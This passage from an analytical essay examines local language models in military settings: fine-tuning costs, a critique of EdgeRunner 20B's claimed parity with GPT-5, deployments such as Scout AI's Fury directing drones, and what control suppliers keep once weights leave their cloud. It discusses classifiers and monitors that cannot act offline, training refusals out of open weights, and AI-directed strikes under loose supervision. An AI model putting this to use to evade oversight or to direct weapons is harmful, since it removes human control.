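A laptop's prompt-processing speed gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to train an adapter. Training requires about twice as much computation as reading the same text, because the program goes through the layers forwards and then backwards. Halving the prompt-processing speeds that FitzGerald and colleagues measured therefore gives an optimistic training speed for each machine. The table uses these speeds to estimate the time needed for one pass through the 338 conversations in the CISA training set (about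 76,000 tokens) and for a single batch of the size EdgeRunner AI preferred (about 6.3 million tokens).

| Machine | One pass through 338 conversations | One EdgeRunner-size batch |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 card | 14 seconds | 19 minutes |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | 1.5 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| MacBook Air, M3 | 7 minutes | 9.6 hours |

Each batch adjusts the weights once, and a full run needs many adjustments. These times also hold only if the job fits into memory and the machine doesn't overheat. So a capable laptop could plausibly teach a model a unit's report format overnight, but the work that produced EdgeRunner 20B belongs in a data centre.

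### Turning manuals into 1.6 million questions

Chat models are usually fine-tuned on questions and answers, so EdgeRunner AI used other language models to convert army manuals into that form.

The software first cut each document into chunks. One model wrote a summary of the whole document. A different model then received a chunk together with the summary and wrote several question-and-answer pairs about the chunk. The summary gave context that a chunk lacks, since a page from the middle of a manual may not include the name of the vehicle it describes. FitzGerald and colleagues found that including the summary made the pairs more relevant and accurate.

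After automatic cleaning, another model checked every pair. It kept the good ones, fixed those with small faults such as bad formatting, and threw out the rest. The team rewrote the instructions for these models several times, and each time trained on the results and tested again.

All this can run without a network connection, since the pipeline used vLLM, a free program for running models on one's own servers. But a unit that wants to train a model on its own documents also needs other models good enough to write and check the questions, and the time to run them. FitzGerald and colleagues don't report how many pairs the checker rejected, or how many errors a human found in a sample of those it passed. If the writing model and the checking model misread a table in the same way, the mistake goes into the training data as fact.

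### More than forty runs

EdgeRunner AI made over 40 full fine-tuning runs, and the paper reports nine of them with their settings. These runs show how easily training can damage a model.

The learning rate mattered most. In two runs that differed in nothing else, the team set it at one millionth and at ten millionths. Measured against the final model at its medium reasoning setting, the slower run made 13 percent more errors on the general military test, and the faster one made 128 percent more. On questions about ground combat the figures were 35 and 515 percent. A technician who mistyped one digit could turn a useful model into a bad one, and would need a test set to notice. (Adapters usually take higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so the exact values don't carry over.)

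From reading the model's answers, the team concluded that small batches disrupted its reasoning. The team got the best results with 1,024 to 1,536 records per batch. Batches that large are difficult for field hardware, but a program can imitate one by adding up the gradients from many small batches before it changes the weights. This saves memory but takes just as long.

The team also had the larger gpt-oss-120b write out a line of reasoning for every training record, hoping the small model would learn from it. FitzGerald and colleagues say this made results worse in all cases, but the published figures are mixed. On the 5,000-question general test, the run with reasoning made clearly more errors than the run without it. On the combat medic test, it made slightly fewer errors at the low and medium settings and slightly more at the high one, with every difference well within the margin of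 error. The team guesses that plain questions and answers suit a model that has to absorb facts.

A chat template is the set of markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. The team got better results by training with a different template from the one the model uses in service, and says this did less harm to the model's reasoning. A plausible reason is that training in the usual template on answers without reasoning teaches the model to skip it. However, a comparable run in the usual template made 25 percent fewer errors on the combat medic test at medium reasoning, which would have put it level with GPT-5 there, though it did worse on the other three tests.

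The team recommends five to ten passes through the data, but extra passes brought surprisingly little improvement. A run with a single pass came within 2 percent of the final model's error on the general test at medium reasoning, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Any gains seem to have come mostly early in training.

The model's total gain from training is unknown because FitzGerald and colleagues publish no score for the original gpt-oss-20b on any of the four military tests. They compare the original and trained models only on general tests. Their results show how the trained model did against GPT-5, but not whether training was the reason. The missing scores matter more because the final rounding back to four bits can erase small changes in the expert weights. On the scale described earlier, a weight that training moves from 2.6 to 2.7 still becomes 3. The attention layers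 are not rounded, so they keep their changes in full.

### The match against GPT-5

Three US Army officers with more than 45 years of combined service vetted three of the test sets, which cover combat arms (mainly infantry), combat medicine and general military knowledge. The company calls these sets "silver" because AI helped to make them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the remaining set, on cyber operations, from scratch, so it is called "gold". The company also used its software to search for questions and answers that appeared word for word, or nearly so, in both the training data and the tests, and removed the few it found.

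Both models answered in free text. A third model, Atla's Selene 1, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect. Selene 1 is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained further for judging. The smaller tests ran two or three times each to reduce the effect of chance.

The company publishes relative errors instead of scores. In each cell below, GPT-5's figure comes first and EdgeRunner 20B's second. Both are percentages above or below GPT-5's error at its medium setting, so lower is better. The verdict is for EdgeRunner 20B compared with GPT-5.

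| Test set and number of questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, 180 | +1 / −4, tie | 0 / −27, tie | +10 / −28, win |
| Combat medic, 446 | +33 / +22, tie | 0 / +32, tie | −10 / +52, loss |
| Cyber, 142 | +65 / +104, tie | 0 / +39, tie | +57 / +43, tie |
| General military, 5,000 | +4 / +10, loss | 0 / −5, win | −1 / −6, win |

The company's worst result was in combat medicine at high reasoning, where EdgeRunner 20B made 69 percent more errors than GPT-5. GPT-5 improved with more reasoning time, while EdgeRunner 20B got worse. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend medium reasoning as the best mix of accuracy and speed. At that setting, EdgeRunner 20B still made about a third more errors in combat medicine, which they count as a tie.

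### Does this amount to parity?

FitzGerald and colleagues write in their abstract that, apart from the two losses, the model "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance". They can fairly claim statistical significance for the three wins but not for the seven ties, because a small test fails to find most differences. To show that two models are equally good, the team would have had to set a tolerable gap beforehand and then show that the true gap was very probably smaller.

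The cyber set is far too small for that. Given the published margin of error, EdgeRunner 20B's true error at medium reasoning could be anywhere from about 70 percent below GPT-5's to 150 percent above it. GPT-5's error on this set rises by more than half when the reasoning setting changes from medium to either low or high, which looks more like noise than a real effect.

The published margins of error give a rough idea of the hidden scores. A test's margin of error depends on the number of questions and the share the model got wrong, so the margins set an upper limit on that share. This calculation assumes that each margin combines the uncertainty of both models, which fits the paper's figures. On the cyber set at medium reasoning, GPT-5 lost at most about 8 percent of the marks and EdgeRunner 20B at most about 11 percent, so a gap of 39 percent amounts to about four questions. On the medic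 set at high reasoning, the limits are 9 percent for GPT-5 and 16 percent for EdgeRunner 20B. The gap on this set, which concerns the treatment of wounded soldiers, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Even if two models were identical, twelve comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false win or loss by chance nearly half the time. The combat arms win is the most likely to be due to chance. The results on the 5,000-question set, where EdgeRunner 20B won twice by about 5 percent and lost once by a similar amount, are more reliable.

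The way the company built the tests may also have helped its model. The silver tests came from the same pipeline as the training data, although with substantially different prompts. The search for overlaps finds repeated questions, but it can miss a test question based on the same paragraph as a differently worded training question. FitzGerald and colleagues do not say that they set any documents aside for testing alone. A model trained on the pipeline's answers may also pick up their style, and a judge that compares each answer with a reference in that style could score its answers higher. All three wins came on silver tests rather than the gold one, but so did both losses, so the pattern is little evidence that the silver tests favoured the model.

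Both models answered from memory, without retrieval or standing instructions, which put GPT-5 at a further disadvantage. EdgeRunner's own product gives its model the relevant pages of the manual. A test that gave both models those pages would be closer to real use, and the benefit of training on the manual might shrink.

The sample questions mostly ask for explanations of doctrine. One asks how artillery units give counterfire support when the enemy is jamming. The medical sample asks what an Army publication on field sanitation expects of a medic, which is a different task from deciding what to do about a casualty. The published runs have scores on these same tests, some on all four and some on only two, so the team may have used the scores to choose its final model. If so, some of the model's lead is due to chance, because the team picked the highest-scoring of many runs. The company keeps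 a separate group of tests for development, which no officer has vetted, but the paper doesn't explain how the team chose the final model.

OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5 several times since August 2025, the date of the version FitzGerald and colleagues tested. The study's results support a narrower claim than the "military task parity" in its title. A 21-billion-weight model trained on US military documents answered general questions about them from memory about as well as GPT-5, the best-known hosted model at the time, and was probably worse at combat medicine. That is still remarkable for a model that fits on a laptop, but outsiders can't check the result without access to the tests.

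### Later military models

A South Korean project answers some of these complaints. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with about 8 billion weights, on public US doctrine and government papers. The team, from two universities and the defence electronics company Hanwha Systems, criticises earlier defence models, including EdgeRunner 20B, for typically relying on a single stage of training and for not publishing a pipeline that others can repeat.

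SALUTE has three training stages. The first trains the model to predict the next token, as in its original training, on about 107 million tokens of military text. The second uses 255,000 question-and-answer pairs drawn from doctrine and from ten years of official defence news. The third uses pairs of answers, one sound and one deliberately flawed, to train the model to favour sound answers.

Park and colleagues mixed in general material at every stage, because a model that trains only on new text tends to lose old skills. In the question-and-answer stage, the general examples at first outnumbered the military ones by almost four to one. FitzGerald and colleagues describe no such mixture, and relied on a low learning rate and large batches to protect the model's general abilities. For the test, Park and colleagues kept 1,200 passages out of all training. This avoids a weakness in the EdgeRunner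 tests, where a training question and a test question can come from the same paragraph. Park and colleagues report that the model did well on defence questions and that its general skills remained competitive.

The project as described couldn't have run without a network connection, because it used GPT-5, a hosted model, to remove bad test questions. This does no harm with public doctrine, but a team with secret documents would need a local model for this step.

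EdgeRunner AI has moved from training on manuals to training on soldiers' own questions. Its August 2026 press release, *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model for Army users. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C) had begun work on its own assistant, CamoGPT, in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and the new model was trained partly on CamoGPT data. 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news item that cites The Defense Post, puts the size of this data at 1.4 million conversations with 17.7 million messages. The developers reportedly removed personal details, questions with no military content, and questions that a model could answer only with outside tools or retrieval. The item wrongly describes CamoGPT as an EdgeRunner product, so its figures need confirmation.

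Real conversations are a better guide to what soldiers ask than questions a model generates from a manual, but the evidence that training on them produced a better model is weak. EdgeRunner AI says that errors fell by up to 37 percent on six new Army tests, which means that 37 percent was the best of the six results. The release doesn't name the model that EdgeRunner-Camo started from or the one it beat, and it leaves the results and method to a separate report. A 37 percent cut compared with a small model that had no further training would be much less impressive than the same cut compared with a leading hosted model.

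The release also calls the model open-weight, but the only distribution it mentions is through EdgeRunner's platform and other systems open to national security partners. When training involved controlled unclassified information, the company used environments at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security grade for cloud systems with sensitive but unclassified data. EdgeRunner-Camo is therefore built to run in isolation but was trained in a secured computing environment away from the front line.

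### Training in the field

The US Army would like soldiers to do some of this work themselves. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, quotes Joe Welch, a senior acquisition official, who wants model developers and soldiers to "have the capability to fine-tune models at the edge". He was discussing the Army's new command system, which two divisions were testing as a prototype. The article reports no language model that soldiers had trained in the field. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI for the same programme, identified limited hardware in the field as the obstacle. Storage and computing are almost unlimited at headquarters, he said, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

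A unit first has to decide whether it needs to train the model. If the model needs current information, such as this morning's reports, retrieval can supply it within seconds, and the unit can delete it the next day. Training makes more sense for lasting requirements, such as a reporting format, local abbreviations or the wording of a particular sensor's alerts. It also creates a new model that nobody else has tested. The EdgeRunner runs suggest that the unit would need a few hundred reliable test questions of its own and someone who can interpret the results, and a patrol is unlikely to have either. Someone would then have to approve the new version before anyone relied on it.

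Federated learning offers a way to combine what several units learn without collecting their data. A central server sends every unit the same adapter. Each unit trains it on local data and returns the changed numbers, keeping the documents at home. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to units with more examples:

new adapter = (n₁/n) × adapter₁ + (n₂/n) × adapter₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of examples at the first unit and n is the total. The units need a connection only when they exchange adapters. A short radio window or a courier with a disk would be enough for a 16-megabyte file.

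Averaging LoRA's B and A matrices separately can lose what the units learned, because the change to the model is the product of B and A, and the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one unit learns B = 1 and A = 1 while another learns B = −1 and A = −1. Both have learned the same change, since both products are 1. But if the server averages the Bs and the As separately, it gets 0 and 0, and the change disappears. One remedy is to give every unit the same fixed A and let each train only B. Another is for the server to average the full products, but the files it sends back to the units are then much larger.

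An adapter can be a security risk even if its training documents never leave the unit. A model can memorise pieces of its training text, so an adapter trained on secret messages may itself have to be treated as secret. The server also has to accept numbers without access to the data they were computed from, which gives an enemy who has captured one unit's laptop a way to influence every unit's model.

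FitzGerald et al. and Park et al. gathered their data in one place before training, so their results don't show how well averaging would work across units with different jobs and unreliable links. CamoGPT suggests a simpler arrangement that the Army already has the means to run. Soldiers use an assistant, a central team collects and cleans their conversations, and a secure data centre trains the next version and sends it out. Specialists handle the heavy computing and the testing. But a unit that has lost its link can't send its conversations or receive the next version until somebody restores the connection or brings a disk.

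## Which armed forces use local models, and for what

Developers have published test scores for military models, but information about how soldiers use the models is harder to find. Most of the public evidence comes from company announcements, research papers and purchasing notices. Purchasing notices show what an army wanted to buy but not whether it was delivered, and demonstrations show only that a system worked at least once under conditions its maker chose.

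The cases below start with models that only answer questions and end with models that direct vehicles. The more a model may do before a person checks its work, the more harm a mistake can cause.

### Answering questions from manuals

A Brazilian project provides the most detail about its design and what its users thought of it. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes MATE, a program that answers fighter pilots' questions from manuals stored on the same machine.

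The software cuts each manual into overlapping pieces of 1,200 characters. A small language model turns every piece into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. When a pilot types a question, the same model turns that into 384 numbers as well, and the software compares the question with each piece:

similarity = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₃₈₄p₃₈₄

q stands for the question's numbers and p for the piece's. MATE first scales every list to the same length, so a higher sum means a closer match in meaning. The software takes the five best pieces, joins them in order and cuts the result off at 4,000 characters. It then gives this text and the question to an open-weight model. In the trial, the model also had a standing instruction to use only this text and to say when the text didn't cover a question.

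Five full pieces total 6,000 characters, so about two thirds of the fourth piece and all of the fifth never reach the model. The model therefore can't use an answer that appears only in the fifth-best match.

Dantas could not publish classified manuals, so he used a chapter on two-against-one tactics from a book on sale since 1985. He put five questions to each of three models, and three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots, with an average of 933 flight hours, rated the answers from 1 to 5. Mistral NeMo 12B averaged 4.40, Llama 3.1 8B 4.13 and Qwen 2.5 14B 4.00.

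These averages are a poor guide to which model is best. Mistral scored higher than Llama on only one question, and the two had identical averages on the other four. On a question about the weaknesses of an older formation, every pilot gave every model a 3. Dantas suspects that the retrieval step supplied the wrong passages, which would explain why changing the model made no difference. The pilots also rated the relevance of the retrieved text (3.67) lower than the clarity of the answers (4.33).

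The chapter answered all five questions, so the trial didn't test whether the models would indicate when they had no answer. Dantas also doesn't report how the models answered without the chapter, and they may have already learned about these well-known tactics in their original training. The pilots gave full marks for speed compared with looking things up by hand, but Dantas doesn't name the computer. At 4 bits per weight, the 12-billion-weight model would take about 6.5 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Dantas calls the results exploratory. He suggests that MATE could eventually run on board an aircraft, but says its voice module is still too heavy for routine use in flight.

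American military users have had a similar tool since July 2025, when EdgeRunner AI opened a free public beta. Military Embedded Systems reports that anyone with a Defense Department email address could download it for Windows or macOS. It is more widely available than a research prototype with three reviewers, but the company's announcement doesn't include how many people used it or what they used it for.

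### Summarising, translating and sorting text

EdgeRunner AI also advertises its beta for summarising documents, translating and transcribing speech. These tasks suit a local model because the user usually has the original text and can check the result against it. Translation is an exception, because soldiers who need it usually don't know the original language well enough to check the result.

The clearest published case from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), involves software code. Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. In a 2025 paper, they described using GPT-3.5, an older hosted model from OpenAI, to summarise code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely within military networks.

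*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Military Times, describes the case. The unit needed OpenAI's model only to produce training examples. After that, OpenAI could neither see nor stop the work. Reuters says the researchers used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code, which is hard to reconcile with their wanting a local model to avoid the risk of sending secret code to an American company. They may have sent OpenAI only harmless code and kept the secret code for the local model.

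Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which describe distillation. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters verified the literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases. Cheung told Reuters that the researchers want the reasoning of Western models in "smaller systems they can control and deploy locally". The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* adds that some researchers develop ways to hide evidence of copying.

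The review is good evidence of what interests Chinese military researchers, but a paper or patent doesn't show that any unit uses the system. Many of the cases also don't involve soldiers using language models. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring. (Anthropic says it does not offer Claude commercially in China.) The examples closest to combat use involve models that recognise images or targets. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video after losing contact. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations at sea.

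Purchasing records are better evidence of what the PLA wants to put into service. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, draws on three years of PLA procurement documents. CSET found requests for bids to deploy models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published further records in a joint report on Chinese models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA asked in October 2024 for Z.ai's GLM models to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. The committees' Republican chairmen are making a policy case, and in their foreword they compare Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress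 later paid to remove from American networks. The PLA's own notices are still useful evidence despite the chairmen's political aims, but they record only what the PLA wanted.

Intelligence staff can use language models to read large amounts of text. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for this purpose. It also judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. One known example is ChatBIT, which military-linked researchers built on Meta's Llama 13B. Its developers did not say whether it had entered service, according to Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

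### Planning and staff work

A planning model proposes what a force should do, and a proposal is harder to check than a summary. In October 2025 IBM released the IBM Defense Model, which it offers for defence planning, analysts' reports and wargames. Janes (2025), the defence-information company that helped to build it, says it can run on air-gapped networks and at the edge. The developers based it on IBM's open Granite models and trained it to interpret current data from trusted sources instead of recalling memorised facts. On an isolated network, that data is only as recent as the last update. These claims about the model come from its sellers, whose announcement names no military customer.

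The PLA has also looked for planning tools. In January 2026, according to IANS, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Supporting both would let the PLA switch between them without replacing the hardware.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a conventional planning team. The Decoder relayed the figure from an earlier Reuters investigation. At that speed, each scenario takes 4.8 milliseconds. In that time, the RTX 5090 gaming card that EdgeRunner AI tested with gpt-oss-20b could process about 50 tokens of input, or a couple of sentences, with no time left to generate an answer. Unless the university used a very large computer, its language model probably set up the problem and ordinary simulation software ran the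 scenarios. The comparison with human planners also covers only speed, so it is not evidence that the system's plans were better.

US Special Operations Command Pacific approached the problem by first identifying what its staff have to do. Bala Selvam, a former Marine, became its chief technical officer in early 2025. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* reports that he asked senior leaders to list everything they expected people to do. He had expected hundreds of items and got about ten. He then took away his colleagues' computers, put their tasks on whiteboards and returned each tool only when someone could explain what it was for.

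With Joshua Hobgood of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Selvam then planned a set of small computing clusters, or nodes. Each would serve a battalion, whereas the larger nodes now in use cover divisions of 20,000 troops or more. The smaller nodes would need less power and might be harder for an enemy to target. Their scale is somewhat unclear, because Defense One puts a battalion at a few thousand troops but in one place calls the nodes "brigade-sized". The publication describes the work as a pilot programme and does not name the model or processor.

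Under the plan, commanders' orders would specify which tasks go to people and which to agents. Hobgood gave the example of a list of ten tasks, six for humans and four for agents, with instructions on how the agents should take over. Such an order would record what the agents may do and who allowed it. But staff tasks often depend on each other. If an agent summarises the incoming reports and an officer chooses a course of action from the summary, the order assigns the decision to the officer, but the agent has already selected the information the officer reads.

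Hobgood said the original design assumed that the nodes would stay connected until a conflict began. Most inference would run in the AWS cloud, and the tools at the edge would keep sending data back so that the system could learn. Over the next few months, he and Selvam realised that smaller models could do more of the work on the nodes.

Selvam stresses that his command's second-largest data centre is 9,000 miles from its Hawaii headquarters. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance in about 70 milliseconds. The delay matters for fast-moving sensor data, but a person waiting several seconds for a language model's answer would hardly notice it. The better reasons to run such a model on a local node are the volume of data that must cross the link and the risk that the link fails.

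In July 2026 the software company Ditto announced that Project Dynamis, a Marine Corps project to develop new command systems, would evaluate its networking software. The software lets nearby devices exchange data over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or radio without a central server, according to *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* (ExecutiveBiz, 2026). *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Ditto presents this as a way to keep AI tools working when the cloud goes down. The software isn't a language model, but a unit could use it to pass fresh documents from laptop to laptop for a model that relies on retrieval.

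### Directing vehicles and drones

Scout AI, a California company founded in 2024, has gone furthest in public towards letting a language-based model direct machines. In February 2026 it showed a film of its system, Fury, controlling a ground vehicle and several drones. The company says it filmed real vehicles on real terrain, with no script and nobody steering them (Scout AI, 2026).

A commander gave Fury an objective through the company's command software. Fury wrote a plan and submitted it for approval. Once the commander approved the plan, Fury could give each vehicle its task in plain language, watch the video and position data, and change the plan as things developed. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next actions itself. It ended the mission by assessing the damage. The company says a human operator remained "in the loop for supervision"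 throughout.

If a system needs a person's approval before it strikes, that person can prevent the strike by doing nothing, whereas a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and intervene in time. Scout AI reported that the commander approved the plan, but not whether anyone had to approve the strike once the drone had found its target. In its funding announcement two months later, Scout AI described a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents", apparently referring to the same demonstration. Both descriptions could be true if the commander approved the plan at the start and could only interrupt it afterwards.

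Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and writes commands in JSON, a structured text format that the vehicle's existing software accepts. Scout AI doesn't have to alter the autopilot, so any limits built into it should still apply if Fury makes a mistake. The company says Fury also enforces rules about timing, mission phases and "operational authorities", but doesn't explain whether separate, conventional software checks that they are followed. If the model that writes the commands is also the only check on them, the same error could produce a bad command and let it through.

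In its announcements, the company hasn't named the model behind Fury or the computer it ran on. According to OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war*, the company's technology chief, Collin Otis, told TechCrunch that the work builds on existing large language models. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes Fury as a vision-language-action model, which takes video and a written instruction as input and outputs actions for a robot. Developers make this type of model by taking one that already handles images and text and training it on recordings of robots at work.

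Scout AI says Fury can run at the edge with poor communications, but it published no test with the link cut. The company reported $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year. It plans to use Fury for logistics first and for autonomous weapons soon after.

China's state arms maker Norinco has made a similar but vaguer claim. In February 2025 it presented the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour and is supposedly powered by DeepSeek. HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială*, a Romanian account of the earlier Reuters investigation, notes that Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built. Driving at that speed requires cameras or other sensors and fast control software. A language model might interpret orders or plan a route, so DeepSeek could run only a small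 part of the vehicle.

### Ukraine and Europe

Ukraine has a strong reason to want local models, but its best-known computing decision was to move data to Western clouds, where Russian missiles could not destroy it. By mid-2022, its ministries, universities and companies had moved more than ten petabytes. Kaluderovic (2026), in *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, argues that this saved the state's records but left military operations exposed if Russia cuts the connection. She describes a hypothetical mission in which 800 drones lose their cloud link after 18 minutes and continue with outdated instructions. Her scenario concerns software that coordinates sensors and drones, which a language model on a laptop would not replace.

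The Swedish Air Force has worked with Scaleout, a company that builds software for running and training models across scattered machines. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, explained in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that a node that loses contact keeps using the last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. This design would also suit language models, but Hellander was discussing battlefield AI in general, and his company sells this kind of software.

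TechRadar also reports that the American software company Palantir has begun to deploy shipping containers full of Nvidia hardware in place of large data centres. A container could hold the biggest open-weight models, which no laptop can, but it would need far more power and be much easier to find.

### How much of this is use in combat

The table lists the main cases by task and gives the furthest stage that the named source supports.

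| Task | Case and model | Hardware | Stage | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Brazil's MATE, with Llama, Qwen or Mistral | Local computer, type not given | Rated by three pilots | Its developer, Dantas |
| Answer questions, summarise, translate | EdgeRunner-Tactical-24B, United States | Windows and Mac computers | Public beta for military users | Vendor, in Military Embedded Systems |
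| Summarise code | Chinese model trained by PLA Unit 96941 | Military network | Research paper | Reuters, in Military Times |
| Office work | GLM, China | Military office network | Purchasing notice | House committees, in IANS |
| Plan | IBM Defense Model, on Granite | Air-gapped or edge systems | On sale | Vendors, in Janes |
| Support command | DeepSeek and Qwen, China | Servers | Purchasing notice | House committees, in IANS |
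| Staff tasks | Special Operations Command Pacific, model not named | Battalion-size nodes | Pilot programme | Command and AWS, in Defense One |
| Direct vehicles | Scout AI's Fury, base model not named | Not given | Filmed demonstration | Vendor, Scout AI |
| Support combat | Norinco P60 with DeepSeek, China | Vehicle | Public presentation | Reuters, in HotNews.ro |

None of these cases documents a local language model in combat. Defense One comes closest, reporting that some of the new "workflows" had already been used in the US war on Iran. But the Pentagon official it quotes, Cameron Stanley, was talking about the War Data Platform, which supplied dozens of new data feeds to other software during the fighting. His remarks are evidence of better data handling in wartime, but they don't show that language models were running at the front.

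The Chinese evidence also does not show use in combat. In July 2026 the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise, and wanted it to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Public sources probably miss much of the actual use. China treats the workings of its newest weapons as a state secret, and the House report has a classified annex. Ordinary use could be just as hard to detect, because a soldier who translates a captured document on a disconnected laptop sends no request that a supplier could log.

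## What control a supplier loses when a model leaves its cloud

A company that hosts a model can read users' prompts, block requests with a classifier, replace the model, suspend an account, or refuse a customer. It usually loses the first four powers when the model runs on someone else's hardware, even if the weights are closed. It can still choose its customers unless it publishes the weights.

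Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model for US national security users, falls between a hosted service and a public download. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights, but it supplies the model to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) or to one of the Department's main contractors. After delivery, Anthropic can't see the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

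| What the supplier may want to do | Model in the supplier's cloud | Claude Gov, supplied to the Department | gpt-oss on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and answers | Yes, within the contract | No | No |
| Block a request with a classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Change the model | Yes | Only by supplying a replacement | Only by publishing a new model, which users may ignore |
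| Suspend use | Yes | No, but it can withhold the next version | No |
| Choose its customers | Yes | Yes, before delivery | No |
| Set terms of use | By contract | By contract | By public licence |

To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. This protects the Department from changes it didn't ask for, but a known fault remains until the new model passes the tests.

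The supplier trained the model, so it still influences the model's behaviour in all three arrangements. However, someone who holds open weights can try to train the model's refusals away.

Hosting doesn't guarantee that a supplier will notice misuse either. The Chinese military researchers who used GPT-3.5 to make training examples did so through OpenAI's own service.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department

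OpenAI chose to rely on the control that comes with hosting its models. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and expanded on 2 March, concerns classified systems. OpenAI rules out three uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The Department reaches the models only through the cloud. OpenAI runs the safety stack and can update the classifiers, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system. The company says it won't supply models without safety training. It also won't put its models on edge devices, because they might be used there in lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Department breaks the terms.

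The contract gives the Department more freedom than OpenAI's three rules suggest. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The contract forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where a law, a regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI's rule against this use has no such condition. If Department policy allowed a particular weapon to act without human control, this clause would not stop the model from directing it. OpenAI would then have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and its refusal to supply edge devices.

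OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force today, so a later change couldn't loosen the limits. In the contract language it quotes, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a version date (25 January 2023). The March addition is stricter on surveillance and bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement.

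OpenAI also argues that the cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on the device. A drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its link does need the model on board, but if the connection is good, an agent in a data centre could send the drone a new instruction every few seconds. The classifiers would then have to recognise what the instructions were for, and an order to move a vehicle to a grid reference can look the same in a supply run and an attack.

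### The models OpenAI gave away

OpenAI had released the gpt-oss models almost seven months before it signed the agreement. Anyone, including the Department, can put them on an edge device without OpenAI's consent. EdgeRunner AI had already built its military version.

OpenAI's two positions are legally compatible. The agreement covers the system OpenAI delivers to the Department, and OpenAI itself isn't installing gpt-oss on drones. The company can also point out that the open models were weaker than GPT-5 when all three were new, and that the larger open model stayed below "High" risk in OpenAI's own tests.

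The positions are harder to reconcile in principle. OpenAI's rule applies to "OpenAI technology", which includes gpt-oss. The company's risk tests concerned biology and cybersecurity, so they are little evidence about weapons. A weaker model is also not clearly safer in a weapon, because it would probably choose the wrong target more often. Keeping the best models off edge devices does help if the danger is that a capable model would make autonomous weapons practical, but perhaps not for long, since models that fit on a gaming graphics card appear to be only about a year behind the frontier.

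In practice, the agreement restricts what the Department can do with OpenAI's best models but leaves the Department free to try the same things with the models OpenAI has published.

### A machine that switches models by itself

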